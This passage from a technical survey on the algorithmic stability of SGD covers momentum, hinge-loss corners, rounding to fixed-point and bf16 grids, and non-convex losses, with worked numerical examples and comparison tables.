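Short training keeps twin runs close together, but it may leave the model with a high training loss. The optimisation error is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. The expected test loss is at most the sum of the expected minimum training loss, the expected optimisation error and the uniform stability ε. Longer training usually lowers the optimisation error but raises the bound on ε.

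To compare the two, Hardt and colleagues take the average of the weight vectors that SGD visits as the final model. The distance between the two averages is at most the average of the distances d_1, …, d_T. Since the bound on d_t grows linearly with t, averaging roughly halves the stability bound, from 2αLT/n to αL(T + 1)/n. After ten epochs of the earlier example, the bound is 0.1 rather than 0.2. With strong convexity, the distance levels off early, so averaging over a long run hardly lowers the bound.

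Averaging also helps with the optimisation error. A classical result of Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin limits it, for the averaged weights, to

D²/(2αT) + αL²/2

where D is the distance from the initial weights to a minimum of the training loss. More steps reduce the first term. The second comes from the noise of using one example at a time, and only a smaller step size reduces it.

If D = 1, α = 0.01 and the other numbers are as before, the optimisation error after one epoch is at most 0.006 and the stability bound is 0.01, for a total of 0.016. After ten epochs, the bound on the optimisation error has fallen only to 0.0051, while the stability bound has risen to 0.1.

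More passes pay off only if the steps get shorter. Minimising the sum of the bounds over α gives

α = D/(L√(T(1 + 2T/n)))

For one epoch this step size is 0.0026, and the total falls to 0.0077. For ten epochs it is 0.00031, and the total is 0.0065. The product αT, which determines the stability bound, rises only from 129 to 154. However large T becomes, the total never falls below √2·DL/√n, or 0.0063 here. The classical guarantee for a single pass is lower, at DL/√n, but it requires a fresh example at every step, so it does not apply to a second epoch.

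Full-batch gradient descent can reach the same order of accuracy, but it needs more gradient computations. After T steps, its optimisation error is of order 1/T and its stability bound is of order T/n, so the two balance at about √n steps, each of which needs n gradients. For n = 50,000, that is about 11 million gradients, compared with 50,000 for one epoch of SGD. Hardt and colleagues mention that this comparison follows from generic bounds for convex losses.

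Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how stable an algorithm can be while fitting the data quickly. The sum of stability and optimisation error is an upper bound on the excess test loss, the amount by which the test loss exceeds the lowest possible. No method can learn from n examples with a worst-case excess test loss below a certain floor, which is of order 1/√n for smooth convex losses on a bounded region and 1/n for strongly convex ones. The sum therefore cannot fall below this floor at any step of any iterative algorithm.

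This limits how fast an algorithm can converge. If its uniform stability after T steps is at most s(T)/n, and its worst-case optimisation error does not depend on n, then that error is at least c/√n − s(T)/n for every n, where c is a constant. Choosing n to maximise this expression gives a lower bound of about c²/(4s(T)). Gradient descent has s(T) proportional to T, so its optimisation error cannot fall faster than 1/T, which is its known rate. Conversely, an algorithm whose error falls like 1/T² must have a worst-case stability that deteriorates at least like T²/n.

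### Momentum and acceleration

Such an algorithm exists. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a way to speed up full-batch gradient descent on smooth convex losses so that the optimisation error falls like 1/T². It uses momentum, which means that each step also repeats part of the previous movement. If F is the training loss, the method alternates between

- x_t = y_{t−1} − α∇F(y_{t−1})
- y_t = x_t + ρ_t(x_t − x_{t−1})

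where the momentum coefficient ρ_t is (t − 1)/(t + 2) in a common version, and so approaches 1. An older variant, Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method, adds a fixed fraction ρ of the previous movement to an ordinary gradient step.

Hardt and colleagues left the stability of momentum as an open question and suspected that momentum might speed up training but increase test loss. For quadratic losses, Chen and colleagues bounded the uniform stability of Nesterov's method by 4αL²T²/n and that of the heavy-ball method by 4αL²T/((1 − √ρ)n). They conjectured that both bounds hold for all smooth convex losses. After 500 full-batch steps with n = 50,000, L = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.0002 for plain gradient descent, 0.008 for the heavy-ball method with ρ = 0.9, and 0.2 for Nesterov's method.

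Attia and Koren (2021) disproved the conjecture for Nesterov's method in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*. They constructed a smooth, convex and Lipschitz loss with a single weight, and the distance between twin runs on this loss grows exponentially with the number of steps.

A simplified calculation of theirs shows how this is possible. The momentum coefficient is 0.9, the step size is 1/β, and two runs are a distance p apart. If the loss between them has the maximum curvature β, a step can close the gap completely. This moves the runs by p relative to each other, and momentum repeats nine-tenths of that movement at the next step. If the loss is flat at the next two steps, the runs move 0.9p apart in the opposite direction and then a further 0.81p, so the gap grows to 1.71p. When the runs next reach a region of maximum curvature, the cycle starts again from this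 larger gap. Plain gradient descent has no momentum, so a closed gap stays closed until the differing example is used again.

The growth depends on a curvature that switches between 0 and β at the right moments. With a quadratic loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so a small initial gap grows at most linearly. Attia and Koren build their loss by simulating the two runs and placing a stretch of maximum curvature between them at regular intervals. The gap at least triples from one stretch to the next.

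To turn this into a result about data, they choose the differing example so that it affects only the first step, moving one run by an amount of order 1/n. All later growth in the gap between the runs comes from the other examples and the momentum. After a number of steps proportional to log n, the uniform stability is at least L²/(3β), which does not shrink as n grows. With n = 50,000 and α close to 1/β, their construction reaches this level after about 150 steps. The bound for plain gradient descent after 150 steps is 0.006·L²/β. They left open whether another method can combine Nesterov's speed with a stability that deteriorates only polynomially.

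Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, nevertheless proved what their title announces. Their theorem covers both kinds of momentum, with a constant coefficient ρ anywhere from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The two results differ in almost every assumption:

| | Attia and Koren | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | full-batch | one random example per step |
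| Momentum coefficient | rises towards 1 | constant, below 1 |
| Step size | up to 1/β | at most of order (1 − ρ)²/β |
| What they measure | uniform stability | average squared distance, for data from a distribution |
| Loss | one constructed convex, smooth, Lipschitz loss | any non-negative, convex, smooth loss |
| Growth with T | exponential | polynomial |

Lei and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the random gradients and the weaker measure of stability. Random gradients make a large difference even without averaging over datasets. The twin runs are identical until SGD first draws the differing example, which happens within T steps with probability at most T/n. If gradients are no longer than L and momentum coefficients never exceed 1, neither run can travel further than order αLT² in T steps. The expected distance between the runs is therefore at most of order αLT³/n, a crude bound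 but not an exponential one. In full-batch training, the changed example always affects the first step, so every pair of runs starts with a small gap that momentum can enlarge.

The short steps and constant momentum give a much better bound than this. For the heavy-ball version, Lei and colleagues show that the expected squared distance after T steps is at most

[2(1 + ρ)²/(1 − ρ)³ + T/((1 − ρ)²n)] · (8eβα²/n) · Σ E[training loss at step t]

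where e is about 2.718 and the sum runs over the T steps. The Lipschitz constant L does not appear. A non-negative β-smooth loss satisfies ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2βf, so an example that the model fits well has a short gradient and adds little to the distance.

In long training, the term with T in the square brackets dominates, and the distance grows in proportion to αT/((1 − ρ)n). For plain SGD it grows in the same way, with α in place of α/(1 − ρ). Comparing these two quantities is natural because with momentum a gradient eventually moves the weights by α(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = α/(1 − ρ) times its length. In shorter training, momentum can reduce stability more, by up to a factor of order 1/(1 − ρ)^(3/2), or about 32 for ρ = 0.9.

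The condition on the step size is strict. For ρ = 0.9, α can be at most about 0.0025/β, so even at maximum curvature a single gradient closes no more than 0.25% of a gap, whereas in Attia and Koren's cycle it closed the whole gap. Still, the theorem allows much more momentum than earlier work did. Lei and colleagues cite a proof for strongly convex losses, by Ali Ramezani-Kebrya and others, that requires ρ to be below αβγ/(3(β + γ)). With α = 0.01, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.01, that limit is about 0.00003.

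Momentum need not harm the test loss either. Lei and colleagues show that training with momentum, using a suitable step size and at least about n/(1 − ρ) steps, gives an expected excess test loss of order √(R*/n), where R* is the lowest possible test loss. If R* is below 1/n, the order improves to 1/n. For a fixed positive R*, the √(R*/n) rate matches the 1/√n lower bound of Chen and colleagues.

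### From the average dataset to a single one

The guarantees for the test loss so far are averages over datasets, while the high-probability bounds mentioned in the first section apply to a single dataset. If a deterministic algorithm has uniform stability ε and a loss between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its training and test loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is a sampling error of order M√(log(1/δ)/n), which would be present even if the model did not depend on the data. The second depends on ε.

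Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen list the earlier versions, by Bousquet and Elisseeff, by Feldman and Vondrák, and by Olivier Bousquet, Yegor Klochkov and Nikita Zhivotovskiy. The table evaluates each version for n = 50,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.01. It uses ε = 0.02 for one epoch on a convex loss and ε = 0.004 for the strongly convex case. It leaves out constant factors, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

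| Result | Stability part | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | ε√(n log(1/δ)) | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(Mε log(1/δ)) | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε log n · log(n/δ) | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | ε log n · log(1/δ) | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε log(1/δ) | 0.092 | 0.018 |

The sampling error is about 0.01 in both columns. The 2018 bound is smaller here than the 2019 and 2020 bounds, but it shrinks only like √ε, so the later bounds are smaller when ε is close to 1/n.

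Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also replace M in the main part of the sampling error with the standard deviation of the trained model's loss on new examples, which is small when the test loss is small. If the test loss and ε are both of order 1/n, so is the whole bound at a fixed δ. For the exact minimum of a γ-strongly convex, L-Lipschitz training loss, they show, without assuming smoothness, that the excess test loss is at most of order L²log(1/δ)/(γn). Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy had proved the same bound with an extra factor of log n in 2021.

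SGD becomes deterministic once we fix the order of the examples before seeing the data. If the order comes from shuffling, each epoch uses every position exactly once. The stability bound of 2αL² per epoch then holds for each fixed order, and ε = 0.02 is unchanged.

Independent draws cover the positions less evenly. In one epoch of 50,000 draws, some position will typically come up seven or eight times, which raises the worst-case ε to about 0.15. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound allows a different sensitivity for each position and uses the root mean square of these sensitivities instead of the largest. The number of draws per position has a mean square of about 2, so the bound uses 0.02·√2, or about 0.028.

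## Convex losses with corners, and parameters stored at limited precision

On a smooth convex loss, a step on a shared example never pushes twin runs apart, so the expected distance between them is at most 2αLT/n. This guarantee requires a gradient that changes gradually and updates that are carried out exactly. Support vector machines, a standard classification method, have a loss whose gradient jumps. Some training programs store weights in formats so coarse that rounding removes most updates. In both cases, a step on a shared example can push the runs apart even though the loss is convex.

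### How a corner separates the runs

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y x·w), for an input x with label y = +1 or −1. The loss falls linearly until y x·w reaches 1 and is zero after that. It has no gradient at the corner, so the algorithm uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any line that touches the graph there and never rises above it.

With a single weight, an example with x = y = 1, and a step size of 0.01, suppose the weight is 0.999 in one run and 1.001 in the other. One step moves the first to 1.009 and leaves the second unchanged, so the gap grows from 0.002 to 0.008. On a β-smooth loss, the slopes at these two points could differ by at most 0.002β, but across the corner they differ by 1, however close the runs are.

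With one weight the damage is limited, because the runs can only overshoot each other. A shared step never leaves them further apart than they were before or than 2αL, whichever is larger. With many weights, each step can separate them in a new direction. If g is the difference between the two runs' gradients on the same example, then

d_{t+1}² = d_t² − 2α⟨g, w_t − v_t⟩ + α²‖g‖²

On a smooth loss with α ≤ 2/β, the inner product ⟨g, w_t − v_t⟩ is large enough for the middle term to cancel the last. On a convex loss with corners, we know only that this inner product is nonnegative. Since g has length at most 2L, the squared distance can grow by up to 4α²L² per step. The worst case occurs when each displacement is perpendicular to the existing gap. By Pythagoras's theorem, T such displacements of length 2αL add up to a distance of 2αL√T.

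In full-batch training the changed example also contributes at every step. It changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n, and this part can point straight along the gap. The recursion becomes

d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² + 4α²L² + 4αL·d_t/n

Bassily and colleagues solve it and obtain d_T ≤ 2αL√T + 4αLT/n, which they round up to 4L(α√T + αT/n). They confine the weights to a ball. If its radius and L are both 1, the distance cannot exceed 2, so the bound is the smaller of 2 and 4(α√T + αT/n). The first term comes from the corners and does not contain n, so more data does not reduce it. The second term also appears in the bound for smooth losses, up to a constant.

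### A loss that reaches the bound

Bassily and colleagues also constructed a loss on which the runs separate this fast, up to a constant factor. An ordinary example has the loss max(0, w_1 − ν, …, w_D − ν), where ν is a tiny positive number and D is the smaller of T and 1/α². A special example has the loss −(w_1 + … + w_D)/K, where K is large. S contains one special example, and all the other examples in S and S′ are ordinary. Both runs start with all weights at zero.

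The run on S′ never moves, because the ordinary loss is flat there. In the run on S, the special example raises all D weights to just above ν at the first step. The ordinary loss now has slope 1 in the direction of the largest weight. All the weights are tied, so the subgradient can point along any one of them, and the next step lowers that weight by almost α. Each following step lowers a different weight, so these displacements are all perpendicular to one another.

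With n = T = K = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the first step raises each weight by 10⁻¹⁰. By the end, the ordinary examples, which both datasets share, have lowered about 10,000 weights by 0.01 each, so the runs are about 0.01·√10,000 = 1 apart. The special example's contributions to the updates add up to a distance of only 0.0001 over all of training.

This construction needs at least D weights and a start exactly at zero. Bassily and colleagues point out that random initial weights would keep the run away from the corner, or let it cross without separating from its twin. They left open whether a similar lower bound holds for random starts. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) proves lower bounds of the same kind for differentiable losses, which have no sharp corner but whose gradients change very quickly. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex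 Optimization*, removed the need for one weight per step by designing a loss on which gradient descent with d weights can continue in this way for about d³ steps.

### SGD and slower steps

For SGD, the expected distance is at most

min(1, T/n)·4α√T + 4αT/n

The extra factor bounds the probability that SGD draws the differing example at least once. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.13 for SGD and 1.27 for full-batch training. The two bounds are equal from one epoch onwards. If SGD visits the examples in a fixed order, the distance is at most 2α√T + 4αT/n for every order, not just on average.

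The step size of 1/√n, which is standard for a single pass, makes the bound uninformative. For n = 10,000 it is 0.01, so α√T equals 1 after T = n steps. To fix this, Bassily and colleagues take much smaller steps and many more of them, with α = n^(−3/2) and T = n².

| n = 10,000 | α = 0.01, T = n | α = 0.000001, T = n² |
|---|---|---|
| α√T | 1 | 0.01 |
| αT/n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bound on the distance | 2 (the diameter of the ball) | 0.08 |
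| Bound on the optimisation error | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Gradients computed by SGD | 10 thousand | 100 million |
| Gradients computed in full-batch training | 100 million | 1 trillion |

The product αT is 100 in both columns, so the weights can travel equally far in total. Dividing a step into 10,000 smaller ones does not change the direct effect of the changed example. But perpendicular displacements combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so their total falls by a factor of 100. It also takes 10,000 epochs of SGD instead of one.

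Under this bound, no other α guarantees the same accuracy in fewer steps. For the optimisation error and the corner term both to be at most of order 1/√n, αT must be at least of order √n and α√T at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second gives √T ≥ n, up to a constant, so T must be at least of order n². Livni proved that, for full-batch training of a model with more weights than examples, about n² steps are necessary in the worst case for an excess test loss of order 1/√n.

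A ridge penalty of strength μ also helps, because its weight decay shrinks the gap at every step. The exact minimum is then stable despite the corners, since Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound does not require a smooth loss. But gradient descent with a fixed step size does not settle exactly at the minimum. Multiplying d_t by 1 − αμ in the recursion above gives a bound that levels off at about 2L/(μn) + L√(2α/μ). With L = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the first term is 0.02. The second term is 1.4 for α = 0.01 and 0.014 for α = 0.000001, so small steps are still needed to keep the bound low.

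### Unstable runs with a good test loss

Classical theory guarantees that a single pass of SGD with α of order 1/√n has an excess test loss of order 1/√n, even if the loss is not smooth. The guarantee covers losses on which twin runs can end up a distance of order 1 apart, so large instability does not imply a poor test loss.

This protection ends with the first pass. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a convex loss on which a second pass with the same step size can raise the excess test loss from order 1/√n to order 1. During the first pass, the weights cannot depend on examples still to come. After it, they can encode the whole training set, and later steps can move them to values that fit those n examples but fail on others. From the end of the second pass on, the worst-case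 excess test loss is of order 1/(αT) + α√T, however the examples are arranged. The second term is the corner term in the stability bound, so stability predicts the test loss correctly in this regime.

This worst-case result holds with probability ½ over the draw of the data, in a model with about 512 weights per training example. Vansover-Hager and colleagues left open how quickly the damage develops during the second pass and what happens when the loss is smooth.

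### Rounding to a fixed grid

Even for a smooth convex loss, the stability guarantee no longer holds if the weights can take only certain values. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, studied weights that are multiples of a fixed spacing Δ, as in fixed-point number formats. Their version of gradient descent computes α∇f exactly, rounds each component to the nearest multiple of Δ, and subtracts the result from the weights.

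Their main example has one weight and the loss f(w; z) = −zLw, where z is 0 or 1. Each full-batch step raises the weight by αL times the fraction of examples with z = 1, rounded to the nearest multiple of Δ. Take α = Δ = 0.01, L = 1 and n = 10,001, and let S have 5,000 ones and S′ have 5,001. The exact update is 0.0049995 on S, which rounds to 0, and 0.0050005 on S′, which rounds to 0.01. With rounding, the weight rises by 0.01 if most examples have z = 1 and otherwise stays the same, so the changed example determines the result of every step.

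After T = 1,000 steps, the run on S is still at 0 and the run on S′ has reached 10, so the distance between them is ΔT = 10. With exact arithmetic, both weights would be close to 5 and 0.001 apart. With 1,000,001 examples and an equally close vote, the exact distance would fall to 0.00001, but the rounded runs would still end up 10 apart.

A vote this close is rare if the data are random. Suppose each z is 1 with probability ½. One example can decide the vote only if the other 10,000 split evenly, which has a probability of 0.8%. Shin and Park's formula gives an expected gap between training and test loss of 0.02, compared with 0.00025 for exact arithmetic. In general the gap can be of order ΔLT/√n, and if only two examples are possible, it is at most 2αL²T/√n. The gap therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, although uniform stability does not improve.

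### Rounding in SGD

SGD avoids the repeated majority vote because it uses the differing example at only one step in n on average. In the same problem, an example with z = 1 raises the weight by exactly 0.01, and an example with z = 0 does not change it. After 1,000 steps, the expected distance is 0.001, the same as without rounding.

For any smooth convex loss with one weight and α < 2/β, Shin and Park bound the uniform stability of SGD by (2αL + Δ)LT/n. If two weights start k grid spacings apart and both take a step on the same example, they are at most k spacings apart before rounding. Rounding follows the same rule for both weights and preserves their order, so they remain at most k spacings apart.

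With two or more weights this argument fails, because rounding each weight separately can change the direction of a step. Shin and Park show this with a smooth convex loss, α = 1 and both runs starting at zero. For Δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the slope of the ordinary examples' loss along the first weight is −0.004999 at the start. This rounds to 0, and ordinary examples never move a run from there. The differing example moves one run by 0.01 along the second weight. There, the slope along the first weight is −0.005002, which rounds to −0.01. Every ordinary example then increases this run's first weight by 0.01, while the other run stays at zero.

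With n = 10,000, the expected distance after 1,000 steps is about 0.48, whereas the bound for exact SGD is 0.002. For T up to n, the worst-case stability is of order T²/n, because the probability of drawing the differing example is about T/n and the distance afterwards grows in proportion to T. The distance grows faster than at a corner because the displacements all point the same way instead of being perpendicular to one another.

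### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding removes the sharp threshold by rounding a number up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average result is the exact number. In the full-batch example, one run's update of 0.0049995 on a grid with spacing 0.01 becomes 0.01 with probability 0.49995 and 0 otherwise. For the other run, the probability of 0.01 is 0.50005. If both runs use the same random numbers, their updates differ at only one step in 10,001 on average, and the expected distance after 1,000 steps returns to 0.001.

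Stochastic rounding has the weakness that its effect can grow with the number of weights. Suppose two runs are 0.000001 apart before rounding, with the difference spread evenly over 10,000 weights. Each weight then differs by 10⁻⁸, and on a grid with spacing 0.01 it has one chance in a million of rounding to different values in the two runs. With 10,000 weights, there is about a 1% chance that at least one weight rounds differently, which puts the runs 0.01 apart. The expected distance is about 0.0001, or 100 times the original distance. Shin and Park proved that even after a single step, the gap between training and test loss can grow like d^(1/4)/n, where d is the number of weights. The gap does not depend on d in this way with exact arithmetic or rounding to the nearest value.

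The table compares the worst-case bounds for T up to n, leaving out constants, the step size and the grid spacing. The row for corners assumes at least T weights, and the last row assumes a fixed number of weights.

| Setting | Full-batch | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss, exact arithmetic | T/n | T/n |
| Loss with corners, exact arithmetic | √T | T^(3/2)/n |
| Smooth loss, nearest rounding, one weight | T | T/n |
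| Smooth loss, nearest rounding, two or more weights | T | T²/n |
| Smooth loss, stochastic rounding | at most T^(3/2)/n | at most T^(3/2)/n |

### Floating-point training

Neural networks are usually trained with floating-point numbers, whose spacing grows with their size. In bfloat16 (bf16), a common 16-bit format, the numbers next to a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away. Shin and Park expect their analysis to carry over as long as the weights stay in a range where the spacing is constant, but leave the general case open.

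The changing spacing can stop the runs from separating further. When the majority vote is repeated in bf16 with both weights starting at 1 and α = 1/128, the run on the losing side of the vote stays at 1. The other climbs by 1/128 per step, which is the spacing between 1 and 2, until it reaches 2 after 128 steps. Above 2 the spacing doubles, so rounding removes the update and this run stops too. The distance then stays at 1 however long training lasts, still far larger than the exact distance after 128 steps, which is 0.0001.

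Shin and Park's model also differs from the usual way of training in low precision. Programs typically keep a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, so that small updates can accumulate, and use bf16 only for computation (*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, 2025). Rounding can put the bf16 copies of the weights from two training runs further apart than their master copies, by up to one gap between adjacent bf16 values per weight, but each update is applied to the master copies. The rounding errors therefore do not add up directly from step to step, although they can still affect the master copies through the gradients.

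A weight in the bf16 copy stays fixed until its master weight crosses the midpoint between two adjacent bf16 values, and then it jumps. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured how often this happens in reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on rewards for its own answers. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, only 0.4–0.5% of the weights in the copy changed at each step.

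Some programs keep no master copy. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) examined 12 open codebases for training models that control robots. In 9 of them, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in bf16 without a 32-bit copy. In Singh's training runs without the copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every check. Adding the copy raised one model's success rate at its default learning rate from 89.0% to 97.7%. Programs like these come closest to Shin and Park's setting, but Singh compared storage formats, not twin datasets, so the experiments do not measure how far rounding separates twin runs.

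Stochastic rounding also works well in practice. In a pretraining experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, models with bf16 weights that used it performed almost as well as models with 32-bit weights, even at the smallest batch sizes. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) reports that, for models of up to 7 billion weights, training with stochastic rounding gave better accuracy than training with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

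## Non-convex losses: what can be proved

Twin runs can move apart on a non-convex loss even without the corners or coarse rounding that can separate them on a convex one. Wherever the loss curves downward, each ordinary gradient step on a shared example widens the gap between the runs.

The formula from linear regression shows how quickly the gap can grow, since its multiplier 1 − αλ exceeds 1 if the curvature λ is negative. Take λ = −0.01, α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, and let the datasets differ by c = 1 in the linear term of one example's loss. After T steps the difference is

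0.1·(1.001^T − 1)

which is 0.01 after 100 steps, 0.17 after 1,000 and about 2,200 after 10,000. With λ = +0.01 it would have levelled off at 0.1. What the changed example adds in the first 1,000 steps accounts for 63% of the final difference.

### Two valleys and a ridge

A loss that curves downward everywhere has no minimum, so this example uses one that curves downward only near 0. The model has a single weight w, and the loss on an ordinary example is (w² − 1)²/4, which has a local maximum at 0 and minima at −1 and 1. The example that differs between the datasets has this same loss with an added term, −w in S and +w in S′. Both runs start at w = 0.

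In full-batch training with α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the first step moves the runs to 0.0001 and −0.0001. After 70 steps they are more than 1 apart, and they end up in different valleys, about 2 apart. With a million examples, the same separation takes about 140 steps, so making the dataset 1,000 times larger only doubles the time.

With SGD, by contrast, both runs stay exactly at 0 until they draw the differing example. With n = 1,000, the probability of drawing it within 70 steps is 7%, so the expected distance between the runs is still below 0.15. After a few epochs, nearly every pair of runs has drawn the example and moved apart. A proof that covers longer training therefore also has to bound how far apart the runs move after drawing it.

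### The delay combined with shrinking steps

Hardt and colleagues do this by shrinking the steps. They assume that the loss on every example lies between 0 and 1, is L-Lipschitz and is β-smooth. The step sizes α_t never increase and are at most c/t. With a = βc, the proof for independent draws goes as follows.

1. Pick a step t₀ no later than n. The probability that SGD has drawn the differing example by then is at most t₀/n. If it has, the proof uses only the fact that a loss between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1. These cases add at most t₀/n to the uniform stability.
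2. In all other cases the runs are still identical at step t₀. From there on, the recursion of the first section gives E d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + a/t)·E d_t + 2cL/(tn).
3. Steps t + 1 to T multiply whatever step t contributed by at most (T/t)^a, because 1 + x ≤ e^x and the sum of 1/k over these steps is at most log(T/t). Adding up the contributions bounds the expected distance by (2L/(βn))·(T/t₀)^a.
4. The uniform stability is therefore at most t₀/n + (2L²/(βn))·(T/t₀)^a. A later t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice is of order T^(a/(1+a)), and the bound is then of order T^(a/(1+a))/n.

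The constant in front of the bound is (1 + 1/a)(2cL²)^(1/(1+a)), or about 2.8 if L, β and c are all 1. The bound stays below 1 until T reaches order n^(1+1/a). For a = 1 and n = 10,000, that is 100 million steps, or 10,000 epochs. For a = 10 and the same n, it is 25,000 steps, or two and a half epochs.

Full-batch gradient descent has no such delay, because it uses the changed example from the first step. That step is also the largest, and every later step can amplify the gap it creates. With a = c = L = 1 and n = 10,000, the first step can put the runs 0.0002 apart. Over 100,000 steps, the factors 1 + 1/t can multiply this gap by up to 50,000, to a distance of 10. In general, the recursion gives a bound of order T^a/n. The cap of 1 on the change in loss does not help either, because it would apply to every full-batch run, rather than only to the small share of SGD runs that draw the example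 early.

The table leaves out constants and uses n = 10,000. Values above 1 carry no information, since the loss lies between 0 and 1.

| a = βc | SGD, 10,000 steps | SGD, 100,000 steps | Full-batch, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 10⁴⁶ |

When a is small, the delay hardly matters because there is little amplification to avoid, but the steps are also short. With step sizes of c/t, the first 100,000 steps add up to only about 12c, so with a = 1 the weights can move no further than they could in about 12 steps of size 1/β.

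### A claimed improvement

Zhang and colleagues argue that this bound is too loose. For SGD with shuffling, step sizes of exactly a/(βt) and T above n, they state a bound of order T^a/n^(1+a), with an extra factor of log n for independent draws. For a = 1, n = 10,000 and T = 100,000, T^a/n^(1+a) is 0.001, compared with 0.03 for the older bound. They also give a lower bound of T^a/(6n^(1+a)) for a below 0.1, and describe their upper and lower bounds as matching. To prove the lower bound, they reuse their quadratic construction for convex losses but change the curvature along the direction of the differing example to −β.

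The proof of the upper bound in their 2021 paper has a gap. It averages over the step t at which SGD first uses the differing example, and each possible t has probability 1/n. When the first use happens at step t, that update can separate the runs by the full 2α_tL, but the proof includes only 1/n of this distance, so it applies the factor 1/n twice.

A simple case shows that the difference is real. Let β = 1 and a = 1, so that α_t = 1/t. Each ordinary example has the loss −w²/2 for w between −1 and 1, extended by straight lines on both sides. The differing example adds −w to this loss in S and +w in S′. Both runs start at 0. If SGD first uses the differing example at step t, the runs move to 1/t and −1/t. The remaining steps multiply both values by about T/t, until they pass 1 and −1. With T = 100,000, every pair of runs that uses the differing example within the first 315 steps ends up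 at least 2 apart. With n = 10,000 and shuffling, this happens to 3% of pairs, so the expected distance is at least 0.06. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the distance, 2LT^a/n^(1+a) with L = 2, is 0.004.

The same calculation for other values of a gives an expected distance of at least order T^(a/(1+a))/n. The older bound therefore depends on T and n in the right way. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound does not rely on the faulty step, but it is too low to match this rate.

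Zhang and colleagues also show that no similar bound is possible with constant steps. For T above n, some smooth non-convex loss has a uniform stability of at least exp(aT/2)/n², where a is now roughly the step size times the strength of the downward curvature. With a = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this exceeds 10¹³ after one epoch. Only an unbounded loss can change that much, but with a bounded loss the trained models can still differ as much as the loss permits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a useful bound for deep networks needs further assumptions about the loss or the data.

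### How networks are actually trained

Few people train networks with steps of c/t, because progress becomes very slow. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared steps proportional to 1/√t and 1/t on ResNet-18, a standard network for classifying images. The 1/√t steps reduced the training error faster and gave better test accuracy.

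As Ma and colleagues explain, the proof does not work unchanged with the longer steps. The worst-case amplification is about exp(βΣα_t), which grows like a power of T only if the step sizes add up to order log T. With c = 1/β and T = 100,000, steps of c/t can amplify an early difference by a factor of about 100,000, while steps of c/√t can amplify it by a factor of more than 10²⁷⁰. The delay still gives a bound of T/n for any step size, but this bound is informative only during the first epoch.

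The smoothness constant β is a bigger problem. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others trained networks by full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size α and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss at the current weights. It typically rose to about 2/α and stayed near that value while the loss kept falling. Since β is at least as large as the sharpness, αβ is at least about 2, and the worst-case expansion factor 1 + αβ is at least about 3. Ten steps at a factor of 3 could multiply a difference in the weights by about 59,000.

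Real runs need not separate this fast. On a quadratic loss, a curvature of 2/α multiplies the gap by 1 − 2 = −1, which turns it around without enlarging it. Tripling the gap would take a curvature of −2/α, which a bound that uses only β has to allow for. (The next section turns to the growth that experiments measure.)

### Sharpness in SGD

Cohen and colleagues' finding does not carry over directly to training in batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained several kinds of image classifier with SGD and found that the sharpness of the full training loss levelled off below 2/α, and at lower values for smaller batches. A different quantity, which they call Batch Sharpness, settled near 2/α for every batch size. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over random batches with weights proportional to the squared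 length of the gradient.

They then changed the step size α in the middle of training. Increasing it made the loss jump, after which Batch Sharpness settled at the new, lower value of 2/α. The full-batch sharpness had been below both the old and the new threshold, so the loss should not have jumped if full-batch sharpness controlled stability. Their experiments cover only image classification, mostly with fixed step sizes and without momentum.

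This result causes the same problem for the stability proofs as the original one. If the average curvature along the batch gradients is 2/α, some batch has a curvature of at least 2/α, and so does the loss on some example in it. Since β in Hardt and colleagues' theorem bounds the curvature for every example, β must be at least 2/α, and the worst-case factor is again at least 3.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full-batch sharpness stays lower. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction, measured from a reference path, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/α. A step changes x to about

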